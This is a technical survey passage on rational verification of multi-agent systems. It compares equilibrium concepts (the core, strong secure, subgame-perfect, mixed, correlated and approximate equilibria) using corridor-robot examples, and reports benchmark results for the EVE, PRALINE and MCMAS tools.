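With LTL goals, the core is never empty. We can reach it from any strategy profile. If some coalition has a beneficial deviation, it switches to that strategy, which guarantees its members' goals from then on. Any coalition that then has a beneficial deviation consists of other agents, and it can switch without endangering the goals already guaranteed. The set of agents with guaranteed goals grows at each step, so the process must end in a profile in the core.

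The bit-matching game therefore has a nonempty core even though it has no pure Nash equilibrium. The agent that misses its goal could flip its bit, but it can't guarantee success because the other agent may respond by flipping too. All four combinations of bits are in the core, so F same fails over the core, whereas it passed A-Nash only because there were no equilibria to check.

The questions corresponding to E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete for the core with two or more agents. ATL\* can express them because they concern what coalitions can force. They can therefore be answered with an existing ATL\* model checker, and replacing a system with a bisimilar one does not change the answers.

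With mean-payoff goals, the core can be empty. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with three agents and four states. The game starts in P, and any two agents can force it into one particular permanent state:

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents who can force it |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| P | −1 | −1 | −1 | (start) |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 |

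All three agents prefer any other state to P. If the plan leads to R, agents 2 and 3 gain by forcing B instead. If it leads to B, agents 1 and 3 gain by forcing Y, and if it leads to Y, agents 1 and 2 gain by forcing R. The core is therefore empty, so every property holds vacuously throughout it.

The core also allows threats that hurt the agent making them. In another example, agents 1 and 2 each choose a or b once. If both choose a, agent 1 achieves its goal. If only agent 2 chooses b, agent 2 achieves its goal. If agent 1 chooses b, neither does. The profile in which both choose a is in the core because, if agent 2 switched to b, agent 1 could also choose b, making both agents fail.

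Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a strong core, which counts a response to a deviation only if all agents who originally achieved their goals still do so. The profile in which both choose a is not in the strong core. Their best algorithm for this version takes triply exponential time. The strong core is never empty with two or three agents, but a computer search found a four-agent game in which it is empty.

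### Protection against spite

Brice studies strong secure equilibria for the design of protocols. A strong secure equilibrium is a profile in which no coalition has a harmful deviation, meaning one that leaves some agent outside the coalition worse off but no member worse off.

In Brice's example, three agents exchange items forever, and each helps the other two to trade. If one helps another to cheat the third, the third stops trading with both. The helper loses its future trades and gains nothing, so it has a reason to stay honest. The concept can also represent agents that are not rational in this way. It represents an agent that nobody can trust as a player who always achieves its goal and so never has anything to lose, and a fully trusted agent as a player who loses whenever anyone else does. For turn-based games with parity goals, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists with given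 payoffs is PSPACE-complete.

Taking turns in the corridor is a strong secure equilibrium, since a robot can stop the other's deliveries only by ending its own. Starvation is not one when goals are yes-or-no, because the starving robot can crash into the other without making its own outcome worse. The profile in which both always go is also a strong secure equilibrium, because neither robot's outcome can get any worse. The concept is therefore most useful when the designer considers only profiles in which every agent succeeds, as a protocol is supposed to ensure.

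### How the concepts compare

If a property holds in every equilibrium in a set, it also holds in every equilibrium in any subset. If it holds in some equilibrium in the subset, it also holds in some equilibrium in the larger set. Refinements of Nash equilibrium, such as subgame-perfect and strong equilibrium, select a subset of the Nash equilibria. A property φ may therefore hold in every equilibrium under a refinement even if it fails in some Nash equilibrium, but the guarantee covers fewer kinds of behaviour. Correlated equilibria, in which agents may follow a shared random signal, form a larger set that includes the Nash equilibria.

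Neither the core nor the set of Nash equilibria contains the other. In the corridor game, the profile in which both agents always go is a Nash equilibrium but is not in the core. If agent 1 always waits and agent 2 goes only in even rounds, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 could gain by going in odd rounds. It is still in the core, because agent 1 could not guarantee its deliveries if agent 2 reacted. A strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium either, since an agent may have a deviation that helps itself and harms nobody.

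The corridor game gives these answers:

| Profiles considered | No crash in all of them? | Both deliver forever in all of them? |
|--|--|--|
| all profiles | no | no |
| Nash, yes-or-no goals | no | no |
| subgame-perfect, yes-or-no goals | no | no |
| strong secure, yes-or-no goals | no | no |
| strong, yes-or-no goals | yes | no |
| core, yes-or-no goals | yes | no |
| Nash, graded preferences | yes | no |

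Taking turns is in each of these equilibrium sets, so no answer is vacuous. Safety holds in three cases, which rest on different assumptions. With graded preferences, each robot must prefer starving to crashing. With strong equilibria or the core, the robots may be indifferent to crashing itself, but they must be able to change strategies together. If they can't coordinate, they can remain in the profile where both always go. No concept in the table guarantees cooperation, because one robot can starve while the other has no reason to change its strategy.

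### The temptation of chaos

A refinement can also leave no equilibria. Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium after every history, so if even one subgame has no equilibrium, the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 can either stop, which achieves its goal, or play the bit-matching game against agent 2. Stopping is a Nash equilibrium. But the bit-matching game has no pure equilibrium, so the full game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and every property holds vacuously.

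This example depends on simultaneous moves. Turn-based games with yes-or-no goals such as LTL formulas always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but three ranked outcomes are enough to change that. In a standard example, which both Brice and Bruyère and colleagues use, play alternates between state a, where agent 1 moves, and state b, where agent 2 moves. At each visit, the agent either leaves, which ends the alternation, or passes the move to the other. The long-run average payoffs are:

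| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|--|--|--|
| agent 1 leaves from a | 1 | 1 |
| agent 2 leaves from b | 2 | 2 |
| nobody ever leaves | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, and consider the visits to a at which agent 1 plans to leave.

- If there are only finitely many, then after the last of them agent 2 can get 3 by always passing, so it never leaves. Agent 1 then gets 0, and would gain by leaving.
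- If there are infinitely many, take any one of them and the next one after it. Between the two, agent 2 must leave, because it would otherwise get only 1 when agent 1 leaves. Agent 1 would therefore get 2 by passing at the earlier visit, so its plan to leave there for a payoff of 1 is a mistake.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The game does have Nash equilibria. In one, agent 1 passes, agent 2 leaves at once, and agent 1 threatens to leave at its next visit if agent 2 does not.

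Brice adds a Leader who makes no decisions and always gets 0. Rational verification with subgame-perfect responses then accepts the false claim that the Leader gets more than 1, and it would accept any other claim too. This is an example of the "temptation of chaos".

His repair uses the smallest workable ε, which now has to limit what an agent can gain by deviating after any history. In this game, that ε is 1. For example, if agent 1 always plans to leave from a and agent 2 from b, agent 1 could gain 1 by passing and agent 2 could gain nothing. The repaired check correctly rejects the claim that the Leader gets more than 1.

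A smallest ε always exists in mean-payoff games, and it can be written in polynomially many bits. An algorithm can therefore find it by binary search, using an NP solver at each step to check whether a given ε is large enough. One more query then determines whether any of the resulting profiles gives the Leader too little. The repaired problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to an NP solver. The original problem is coNP-complete, so the repair probably makes it harder, but not dramatically.

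A less obvious drawback of the repair is that it admits more outcomes. With ε = 1, all three outcomes in the table become possible, so the repaired check is as strict as ordinary model checking in this game. The outcome where nobody leaves qualifies because agent 1 could gain exactly 1 by leaving. The outcome where agent 2 leaves at its first visit also qualifies, because agent 2 could gain exactly 1 by always passing. The repair also requires numerical payoffs. If agents only rank their outcomes, as they may in the games of Bruyère and colleagues, the size of a gain has no meaning.

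Another way to avoid an empty set is to use weak subgame-perfect equilibria, which have to withstand only deviations that change an agent's choice after finitely many histories. In *The Weak Negotiation Function*, Brice gives a shorter proof that mean-payoff games always have such equilibria. He also proves that deciding whether one exists with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria.

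The two approaches disagree about the example. In a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 1 always passes and agent 2 always leaves. If agent 2 passes a few times and then returns to its plan, it still gets 2. Updating the labels for weak equilibria shows that leaving from b is the only possible outcome, so "agent 2 eventually leaves" holds under the weak check but fails under the repaired one. However, the weak check leaves out a profitable deviation, because agent 2 would get 3 if it passed forever.

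### Nash equilibrium as the default

The main argument for using Nash equilibrium in safety checks is that it assumes less than its refinements. If a property holds in every Nash equilibrium, it also holds in every subgame-perfect and every strong equilibrium, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the agents make only credible threats or can coordinate. Nash equilibria also exist in some games where the refinements do not, such as the alternating game.

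Nash equilibrium is also often easier to compute. With mean-payoff goals, E-Nash for an LTL property is PSPACE-complete, whereas Gutierrez and colleagues give an upper bound for the core only when strategies are memoryless.

One drawback of A-Nash is that it can reject a sound system. F yield failed only because of a threat that agent 2 would have been worse off carrying out. Because of such threats, Brice and colleagues consider subgame-perfect equilibria better suited to games that unfold over time. Their argument is convincing for agents that reconsider their options at every step, but weaker for agents that run fixed programs. If agent 2 is programmed to block when asked, it will block even if this doesn't serve its goal at that point. A-Nash accounts for this possibility, but a check over subgame-perfect equilibria does not.

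The refinements are the more cautious choice when checking whether a property holds in *some* equilibrium, because an equilibrium found by E-Nash may depend on an empty threat or be one that all agents would prefer to abandon together.

A designer can also combine the two checks. When A-Nash fails, the strategies in the counterexample show what each agent threatens to do, and a second check can determine whether those strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In turn-based games with parity, mean-payoff or discounted-sum goals, Brice and colleagues can do this in polynomial time for finite-state strategies. If the counterexample fails the second check, it depends on a threat that some agent would rather not carry out, but another counterexample might pass. Neither check covers agents that can make binding agreements, who might settle on a profile that is in the core but is not a Nash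 equilibrium.

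## Chance, randomised strategies and small errors

In the games so far, a profile produces exactly one run, and a formula is either true or false on that run. Many systems involve chance, for example when a network loses messages, and agents may choose their actions at random. A profile then produces many possible runs with different probabilities. This changes what it means for an agent to reach its goal and for a property to hold in every equilibrium.

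### Concurrent stochastic games

In a concurrent stochastic game, the transition function gives a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. A randomised strategy likewise gives a probability distribution over actions, and each agent draws its action independently of the others. Once every agent has a strategy, the system is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Let Pr_σ(φ) be the probability that the run satisfies φ under the profile σ. Then φ holds

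- *almost surely* if Pr_σ(φ) = 1;
- *with non-zero probability* if Pr_σ(φ) > 0;
- *with probability at least p* if Pr_σ(φ) ≥ p.

"Almost surely" is slightly weaker than "on every run". A robot that tosses a coin in each round and delivers on heads will almost surely deliver, because a run of endless tails, though possible, has probability 0.

A-Nash is now the problem of deciding whether φ holds almost surely, or with probability at least p, in every equilibrium. The almost-sure version fails if any equilibrium gives ¬φ a non-zero probability. It is therefore no longer the complement of almost-sure E-Nash for ¬φ, because an equilibrium in which φ has probability 1/2 satisfies neither formula almost surely.

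There is a similar choice in how to model the agents' preferences. An agent may care only about whether its goal holds almost surely, or it may want to make the goal as probable as possible. The bit-matching game, which has no pure equilibrium, shows the difference. If both agents maximise probability, each tosses a fair coin in the only equilibrium, so F same has probability 1/2. If they care only about certainty, every profile in which both randomise is an equilibrium, because neither agent can make its goal certain by changing its strategy. In one such profile, each sets its bit to 1 with probability 0.99. Agent 2, which wants the bits to differ, fails about 98% of the time but still has no reason to change its strategy.

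### Agents that want certainty

Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, study agents of this kind with LTL goals, randomised strategies and unlimited memory. In their main example, a sender and a receiver transmit n blocks of data over a noisy network. In each round, each agent can communicate or stay idle. The network loses each block with probability p, and any gap forces the agents to start again. With ten blocks and a 10% loss rate, an attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. If both keep communicating, the data almost surely arrives, because they can retry indefinitely. But both staying idle forever is also an equilibrium, because neither can transmit alone. "The data eventually arrives" therefore passes E-Nash but fails A-Nash. It holds throughout the core, because two idle agents could switch to communicating together.

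Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete here, as they are without chance. The lower bound holds even for one agent, because deciding whether it can almost surely meet an LTL goal in a random environment is 2EXPTIME-complete. For the upper bound, they adapt the procedure based on punishment regions. A state now belongs to agent j's region if the others can stop j from reaching its goal *almost surely*.

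However, the paper's version of the deletion step is too strict. It keeps a joint action only if, whatever the loser does instead, every possible next state is in the loser's punishment region. For example, a single agent with no choices might face a lottery that meets its goal with probability 1/2. The only strategy profile is an equilibrium, since the agent has nothing to switch to. But the winning state lies outside the punishment region, so the procedure deletes the lottery and reports that no equilibrium exists. One next state in the punishment region, reached with non-zero probability, is enough to stop an agent from meeting its goal with certainty. The lower bound is unaffected, but the proof of the upper bound relies on the faulty condition. The paper is also inconsistent about Non-Emptiness, which it presents first as a special case of E-Nash and later as an open problem.

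### Agents that maximise probability

For most purposes, an agent that distinguishes a 98% chance of success from a 2% chance is more realistic than one that treats them alike. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues study agents that use pure strategies to maximise the probability of achieving their goals in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (2024). They prove that no algorithm can decide whether some equilibrium satisfies φ with probability 1, even when there are only three agents and they move one at a time. An earlier proof for a related problem required nine agents.

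Like the proof for energy games, this proof imitates a two-counter machine, but it uses probabilities instead of stored energy. Agent 0 runs the machine and wants it never to halt. It records each counter's value by how many times it goes round a loop, which affects the other two agents' chances of winning. At regular points, these agents can leave the game, with a 1/2 chance of winning for agent A and a 1/6 chance for agent B. Both are willing to stay only if continuing gives them exactly these chances, which happens only if agent 0 updates the counters correctly. An equilibrium in which agent 0 almost surely reaches its goal therefore exists if and only if the machine never halts.

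As with imperfect information, a limit on memory makes the problem decidable:

| Strategies | E-Nash | Is a given profile an equilibrium? |
|--|--|--|
| unrestricted | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete, for finite-state profiles |
| react to states but not to others' actions | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete, for finite-state profiles |
| at most Sᵏ internal states, where S is the number of game states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
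| memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

To test a profile, the algorithm computes each agent's probability of success and compares it with the best that agent could achieve while the others keep their strategies. When memory is bounded, the algorithm solves E-Nash by guessing a profile and running this test. It solves A-Nash the same way, but looks for an equilibrium in which ¬φ has non-zero probability.

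*Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, by Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, had introduced a logic that can express Nash equilibria in stochastic games. Hyland and colleagues note that translating the memoryless problem into this logic would give only a triply exponential bound on the memory needed to solve it, so their direct method is a large improvement.

Limiting agents' memory can change whether a property holds in every equilibrium. In one two-agent game, agent 2 has no chance of reaching its goal in either of the two memoryless equilibria. A small amount of memory allows another equilibrium, in which the agents behave differently after a lucky first move and each succeeds with probability 1/3. "Agent 2 misses its goal" therefore holds almost surely in every memoryless equilibrium, but not in every equilibrium once the agents have memory. The limit also applies to deviations, so an equilibrium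 among memoryless agents may not be one if an agent can use memory to deviate.

### The corridor game played once

A one-round version of the corridor game shows how much randomisation can matter. Each robot chooses once, simultaneously, and receives a numerical payoff:

| | Agent 2 goes | Agent 2 waits |
|--|--|--|
| **Agent 1 goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number is agent 1's payoff. A crash gives both robots 0, going alone gives 2, and waiting always gives 1.

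There are two pure equilibria, and exactly one robot goes in each. If both went, either could gain 1 by waiting, and if both waited, either could gain 1 by going. The crash probability is therefore 0 in every pure equilibrium.

In a mixed equilibrium, agents may randomise independently, and each maximises its expected payoff. Suppose agent 2 goes with probability q. Agent 1 then expects 2(1 − q) from going and 1 from waiting, so it is willing to randomise only if q = 1/2. By symmetry, agent 1 must also go with probability 1/2, so the robots crash with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The only other equilibria are the two pure ones, in which the robots never crash, so 1/4 is the highest crash probability in any equilibrium.

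Agents can also coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. No agent can gain by disobeying, given what it has been told. Let a be the probability that the device tells both robots to go, b that it tells only agent 1 to go, c that it tells only agent 2 to go, and d that it tells neither. Agent 1 has two conditions to check:

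- When told to go, it gets 2b by obeying and a + b by waiting, so it obeys if a ≤ b.
- When told to wait, it gets c + d by obeying and 2d by going, so it obeys if d ≤ c.

These payoffs are weighted by the probability of the instruction. The conditions for agent 2 are a ≤ c and d ≤ b. Since a is at most b and at most c, and the four probabilities sum to 1, a is at most 1/3. The distribution a = b = c = 1/3 and d = 0 reaches this bound. Under this distribution, if one robot is told to go, the probability that the other is also told to go is 1/2, so going and waiting are equally good.

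A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement, in which each agent decides *before* hearing its instruction whether to follow the device or commit to a fixed action, and no agent gains by committing. In the corridor, agent 1 expects 1 + b − a from following the device and 1 from always waiting, so again a ≤ b. By symmetry a ≤ c, and the maximum crash probability is again 1/3. The two concepts coincide here because each agent has only two actions, so committing to go only changes what an agent does when told to wait. With more actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium may not be a correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria matter partly because no-regret learning algorithms lead to them in the long run.

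Every pure equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed one is a correlated one, and every correlated one is a coarse correlated one, so the worst case can only get worse along this sequence, while the best case can improve. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at an intersection, where the middle car's path crosses those of the other two. The mixed equilibrium with the most equal payoffs gives every car an expected payoff below −9. A signal that lets either the middle car or the other two proceed, with equal probability, gives each car 0.

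Correlated equilibria are also easier to search. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Maximising the probability of a crash instead gives the worst case needed for a safety check. By contrast, the model checker PRISM-games selects equilibria that are best for the agents, by total payoff or by fairness, and a bound that holds for such an equilibrium need not hold for the others.

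### Attitudes to risk

Expected payoff is not the only way to value a gamble. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, compare a certain dollar with a 1-in-40 chance of winning 40 dollars. Both have an expected value of 1 dollar, but someone who urgently needs a dollar would take the first. A risk-sensitive equilibrium is a profile in which no agent can raise the value it perceives by changing its own strategy. One standard measure, entropic risk, assigns a random payoff X the value

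−(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)].

An agent with a positive ρ avoids risk, and an agent with a negative ρ seeks it. As ρ approaches 0, the value approaches the expected payoff. The lottery is worth about 0.03 dollars at ρ = 1 and about 36 dollars at ρ = −1.

When agents have entropic risk, it is undecidable whether some equilibrium gives every agent a value in a required range, because the problem is already undecidable for expected payoff, which is a special case. Brice and colleagues therefore study the two extremes. A *pessimist* values a gamble at the lowest payoff that has non-zero probability, and an *optimist* at the highest. For these agents, the problem is NP-complete in turn-based games where payoffs depend only on the final state, and solvable in polynomial time if all agents are optimists. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) extends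 the NP-completeness result to simultaneous moves, provided that the game ends with probability 1 whatever strategies the agents use.

In the one-round corridor, two pessimists never risk a crash in equilibrium, because any chance of a crash would give a robot a perceived payoff of 0, and it could guarantee itself 1 by waiting. Two optimists can each go with probability 0.99 in equilibrium, because each has some chance of going alone and therefore perceives the maximum payoff of 2, even though they crash 98% of the time. Other equilibria between optimists bring the crash probability arbitrarily close to 1. The safety of the corridor therefore depends heavily on the robots' attitude to risk.

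The extreme measures suit some agents better than others. Brice and colleagues suggest pessimists as models of safety-critical components and optimists as models of hackers, who can try repeatedly until they succeed. An agent that cares only about whether it meets its goal with probability 1 is a pessimist with payoffs 0 and 1. The extreme measures also depend only on which outcomes are possible, so the designer does not need to know their exact probabilities.

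A designer can use these results to check safety by adding a spectator, an optimist that never acts and gets a payoff of 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. Some equilibrium has a non-zero crash probability exactly when the spectator's perceived payoff is 1 in some equilibrium.

### When an agent makes small mistakes

Suppose the robots in the one-round corridor maximise expected payoff. Agent 1 goes, and agent 2 should wait but goes by mistake with probability ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. Agent 1's expected payoff is 2(1 − ε), at least the 1 it would get by waiting. Agent 2's expected payoff is 1 − ε, and it could gain exactly ε by always waiting. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium in which the robots crash with probability ε.

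No pure equilibrium of this game contains a crash, but once agents may make such mistakes, this guarantee fails for every positive ε, even one in a million. A bound on the crash probability can still hold, and a natural way to obtain one is to check all ε-equilibria instead of only the exact ones.

For independent randomisation, let the robots go with probabilities p and q. Agent 1 expects 1 + p(1 − 2q) and could get 1 by always waiting, so in an ε-equilibrium 2pq ≤ p + ε. Similarly, 2pq ≤ q + ε. The crash probability pq is largest when p = q = x and 2x² = x + ε, which gives x = (1 + √(1 + 8ε))/4. With a shared signal, the conditions become a ≤ b + ε and a ≤ c + ε, and the maximum is (1 + 2ε)/3. The largest crash probabilities are then:

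| ε | No randomisation | Independent randomisation | Shared signal |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.340 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.400 |

The first column stays at 0 because, in a pure profile that leads to a crash, each robot could gain 1 by waiting. This result does not cover robots that err at random. The bounds in the other two columns rise gradually with ε. In any one-round game with finitely many actions, the worst case over mixed ε-equilibria approaches the worst case over exact mixed equilibria as ε goes to 0, because any such limit of ε-equilibria is an exact equilibrium.

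How quickly the bound worsens depends on how much an agent loses when the property fails, so a small ε is reassuring only if it is small compared with that loss. If a crash gave each robot 0.99 instead of 0, then when both go, either robot would gain only 0.01 by waiting instead. The pure profile in which both go would therefore be a 0.01-equilibrium. It crashes with certainty, even though every exact pure equilibrium is still safe.

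In repeated games, ε measures the gain over the whole run, not the error rate per round. If agent 1 always goes and agent 2 goes by mistake with probability 0.01 in each round, the robots have about a 63% chance of crashing within 100 rounds, and they almost surely crash eventually. If agent 2's goal is to avoid a crash, it could raise its probability of success from 0 to 1 by always waiting, so the profile is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

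### Algorithms for approximate equilibria

Approximation can also make the computation easier. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, argue that agents are unlikely to change their strategies for a negligible gain. They study turn-based games with memoryless randomised strategies, and ask whether some equilibrium gives each agent an expected payoff in a required range. Their algorithm must answer "yes" if an exact equilibrium does this, and "no" if no ε-equilibrium gives every agent an expected payoff within ε of its range. Otherwise, it may give either answer.

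The approximate version of the problem is NP-hard, and an NP algorithm with access to an NP solver can decide it. The exact version is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities, and one five-player example requires doubly exponentially small ones. An approximate equilibrium can be written with floating-point numbers of moderate length.

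Henzinger and Thejaswini remove the restriction to memoryless strategies in games that almost surely end. The exact problem is undecidable for such games with ten players, but their algorithm solves the approximate problem in exponential time. After enough rounds, the game has almost certainly ended, so the agents' later choices have little effect on expected payoffs. The algorithm therefore works backwards from a fixed number of rounds, recording for each state only each agent's expected payoff under the profile and best expected payoff from deviating. Rounding these numbers to a fine grid leaves finitely many combinations. The approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, and both this result and the exponential-time bound also hold for pure strategies.

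To bound the crash probability, a designer can again add a spectator that gets 1 after a crash, and ask whether an equilibrium gives it an expected payoff of at least δ. As the problem is stated, a "no" rules out a crash probability of δ or more only in *exact* equilibria. A finer grid and a longer horizon would extend the search to all η-equilibria for a chosen η below ε, because cutting off late rounds changes each payoff only slightly. A "no" would then cover agents that make small mistakes. This approach applies to properties that depend on how the game ends, such as a crash in a single delivery task. For games that may continue forever, Henzinger and Thejaswini leave open whether the approximate question is decidable.

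The model's probabilities can also be wrong. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) considers a set of possible transition probabilities and robust Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by deviating under any of them. These equilibria are useful for choosing strategies that remain stable despite uncertainty. They are too restrictive for A-Nash because they exclude profiles that are equilibria under only some of the possible probabilities, which may include the true ones. A safety check therefore has to cover every profile that is an equilibrium under at least one possible set of probabilities.

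## The tools and what they can handle

The main tool for rational verification is EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. It applies the punishment-region procedure to a model that the user writes as a few short programs. Gutierrez and colleagues describe EVE in their 2020 paper and time it against two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. EVE handles all three questions, E-Nash, A-Nash and Non-Emptiness, for agents with LTL goals. The other tools are mostly built for different tasks, such as computing a single equilibrium or testing a profile that the user supplies.

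### Writing a model for EVE

EVE takes input in the Simple Reactive Modules Language (SRML). Each agent is a module that controls its own true-or-false variables. Its *init* commands give the possible starting values, and its *update* commands give the choices in later rounds. A command consists of a guard, which is a condition on the current state, and an assignment of new values. The agent may choose any command whose guard is true. If no guard is true, the agent's variables keep their values.

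In the gossip protocol, the data-replication system from the comparison with ordinary model checking, the variable s1 is true while replica manager 1 serves clients and false while it gossips. With three managers, the first one has these update commands:

- s1 ⇝ s1′ := true (keep serving)
- s1 ⇝ s1′ := false (start gossiping)
- ¬s1 ∧ (¬s2 ∨ ¬s3) ⇝ s1′ := true (return to serving)

The first two commands have the same guard, so a serving manager can choose between them. A manager that gossips alone has no available command, so its state doesn't change until another manager joins it. The user gives this module the goal GF ¬s1, writes the other managers' modules in the same way, and adds the LTL property φ.

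The corridor game is even shorter in SRML. Robot 1 controls a variable go1, which starts as false, and has two update commands, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. Both have the guard ¬(go1 ∧ go2). Robot 2's module does the same for go2. The state d1 is go1 ∧ ¬go2, and a crash is go1 ∧ go2. After a crash no guard is true, so both variables keep their values forever, as the game's rules require.

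According to EVE's code repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, the command `python main.py a` followed by the name of the model file starts an A-Nash check. The letter `e` in place of `a` checks E-Nash, and `n` checks Non-Emptiness. EVE prints "YES" or "NO", and for Non-Emptiness it prints the set of agents that reach their goals with a "YES". For the corridor game and the property G ¬(go1 ∧ go2), the correct answers are "NO" to A-Nash and "YES" to E-Nash.

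A "YES" to A-Nash may be vacuous, so the user should run the Non-Emptiness check as well.

### The 2020 experiments

Gutierrez and colleagues ran the three tools on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and stopped any check after two hours. These are the A-Nash times for the gossip protocol, in seconds:

| Agents | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
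| 3 | 8 | 0.26 | 27.85 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.41 | 548.82 | 3,272.57 |
| 5 | 32 | 25.77 | timed out | timed out |
| 6 | 64 | 336.42 | timed out | timed out |
| 7 | 128 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

MCMAS was the fastest tool with two or three agents, and EVE was the fastest with four or more. But adding a fifth agent multiplied EVE's running time by 18, and adding a sixth multiplied it by another 13, although each new agent only doubles the number of states and triples the number of transitions.

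The A-Nash figures exaggerate EVE's lead. PRALINE and MCMAS have no direct command for E-Nash or A-Nash, so the experimenters used the reduction to Non-Emptiness, which adds two agents who play the bit-matching game. A protocol with five managers therefore became a seven-agent game for those two tools. PRALINE did much better on Non-Emptiness itself, which doesn't need the extra agents. It took 10 seconds with five agents, compared with EVE's 2.3, and 5,156 seconds with seven, compared with EVE's 203. With eight agents, EVE needed 78 minutes and PRALINE timed out. Gutierrez and colleagues write that both rival tools struggled with more than 100 transitions, but PRALINE solved the seven-agent game, which had 2,187. MCMAS did struggle above 100 transitions, and timed out on Non-Emptiness with five agents.

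The second test was a replica-control protocol, in which agents queue for permission to read or write a data item. In state qᵢ, all agents except i vote on agent i's request. If a majority approves, play moves to q₀, where agent i has access. Otherwise it moves to the next request. From the last request, qₙ, play always moves to q₀. Each agent's goal is for q₀ to follow its own request infinitely often. EVE solved A-Nash for eight agents in 747 seconds. PRALINE took 1,555 seconds for five agents and timed out with six, while MCMAS solved it for at most four.

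The paper states that in every Nash equilibrium of this protocol each agent's request succeeds infinitely often, which is puzzling. If all agents always vote no, only agent n ever gets access. The others miss their goals, but none can fix this by changing its own votes, because no agent votes on its own request. This profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Either the model that EVE checked differs from the published description, or the answer is wrong. The times still show how the tools scale, but working through a small instance by hand would be a sensible check before trusting a "YES".

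The third test used the two robots that have to reach opposite corners of a grid. Gutierrez and colleagues generated five random obstacle layouts for each size from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 and ran only EVE. The average times, in seconds, for the smaller grids were:

| Grid | Non-Emptiness | E-Nash for "no collision" |
|--|--|--|
| 3 × 3 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 5 × 5 | 4.73 | 22.51 |
| 6 × 6 | 9.53 | 32.32 |
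| 7 × 7 | 17.69 | 48.90 |

EVE could still handle Non-Emptiness on the 10 by 10 grids, where the game had 916 states on average and the parity game built from it had 3,657.

The E-Nash time jumps by a factor of 14 between the 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 grids, and Gutierrez and colleagues observed another jump between 8 by 8 and 9 by 9. At both points, each coordinate needs one more bit. They attribute the jumps to the automaton for the collision property, which compares the robots' positions bit by bit. An automaton needs only two states to record whether a collision has happened, so the slowdown probably comes from the number of variables it has to read. The two positions take 8 variables on a 4 by 4 grid and 12 on a 5 by 5 grid, which raises the number of possible combinations from 256 to 4,096.

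In all three tests, EVE spent most of its time translating the goals and the SRML program into a parity game. In *Faster Parity Games Solver for Faster Rational Verification*, Najib proposes a student project to replace PGSolver, the program EVE uses to solve parity games, with a faster one called Oink. Going by the 2020 results, this would speed up only the smaller part of the work.

### Same behaviour, different answers

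Another experiment compared the tools on two bisimilar models, which can match each other step for step. The game has three agents, with the goals F p, F q and G ¬(p ∨ q). On the five-state version, EVE found a Nash equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS reported that none exists. On the six-state version, all three tools found one.

The tools give different answers because they define strategies differently. In PRALINE and MCMAS, a strategy depends only on states, so the answer can change with how the modeller draws the graph, as it did in the alarm example.

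EVE's strategies respond to joint actions, so its answers are *bisimulation-invariant*, which means that bisimilar models always have the same equilibria. Two bisimilar models allow the same sequences of joint actions, and each sequence makes the same basic statements true at each step in both models. A strategy for one model therefore also works in the other, where it meets the same goals and agents can deviate in the same ways. A user can replace a model with a smaller bisimilar one before running EVE without affecting the answer, which is not safe with the other two tools.

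EVE assumes that every agent sees every action, so its answer isn't right for every system. If the real agents see only the states, as transmitters on a shared radio channel might, EVE can report an equilibrium that relies on threats they couldn't carry out, because they wouldn't know whom to punish. PRALINE's definition fits such agents better, provided that the states in the model contain exactly what the agents can observe.

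MCMAS is further restricted to memoryless strategies. When the experimenters expanded the six-state model to 12 states by adding two more layers, MCMAS no longer found an equilibrium, but EVE and PRALINE did. A "no" from MCMAS therefore means only that no equilibrium exists in memoryless strategies.

### What each tool decides

Four other tools appear in work on strategic behaviour. EAGLE checks whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium, PRISM-games handles games with chance, an add-on to the Uppaal model checker searches for equilibria by simulation, and ATL\*AS, from 2025, checks what coalitions can enforce.

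| Tool | Goals | Strategies | Equilibrium concept | What it answers |
|--|--|--|--|--|
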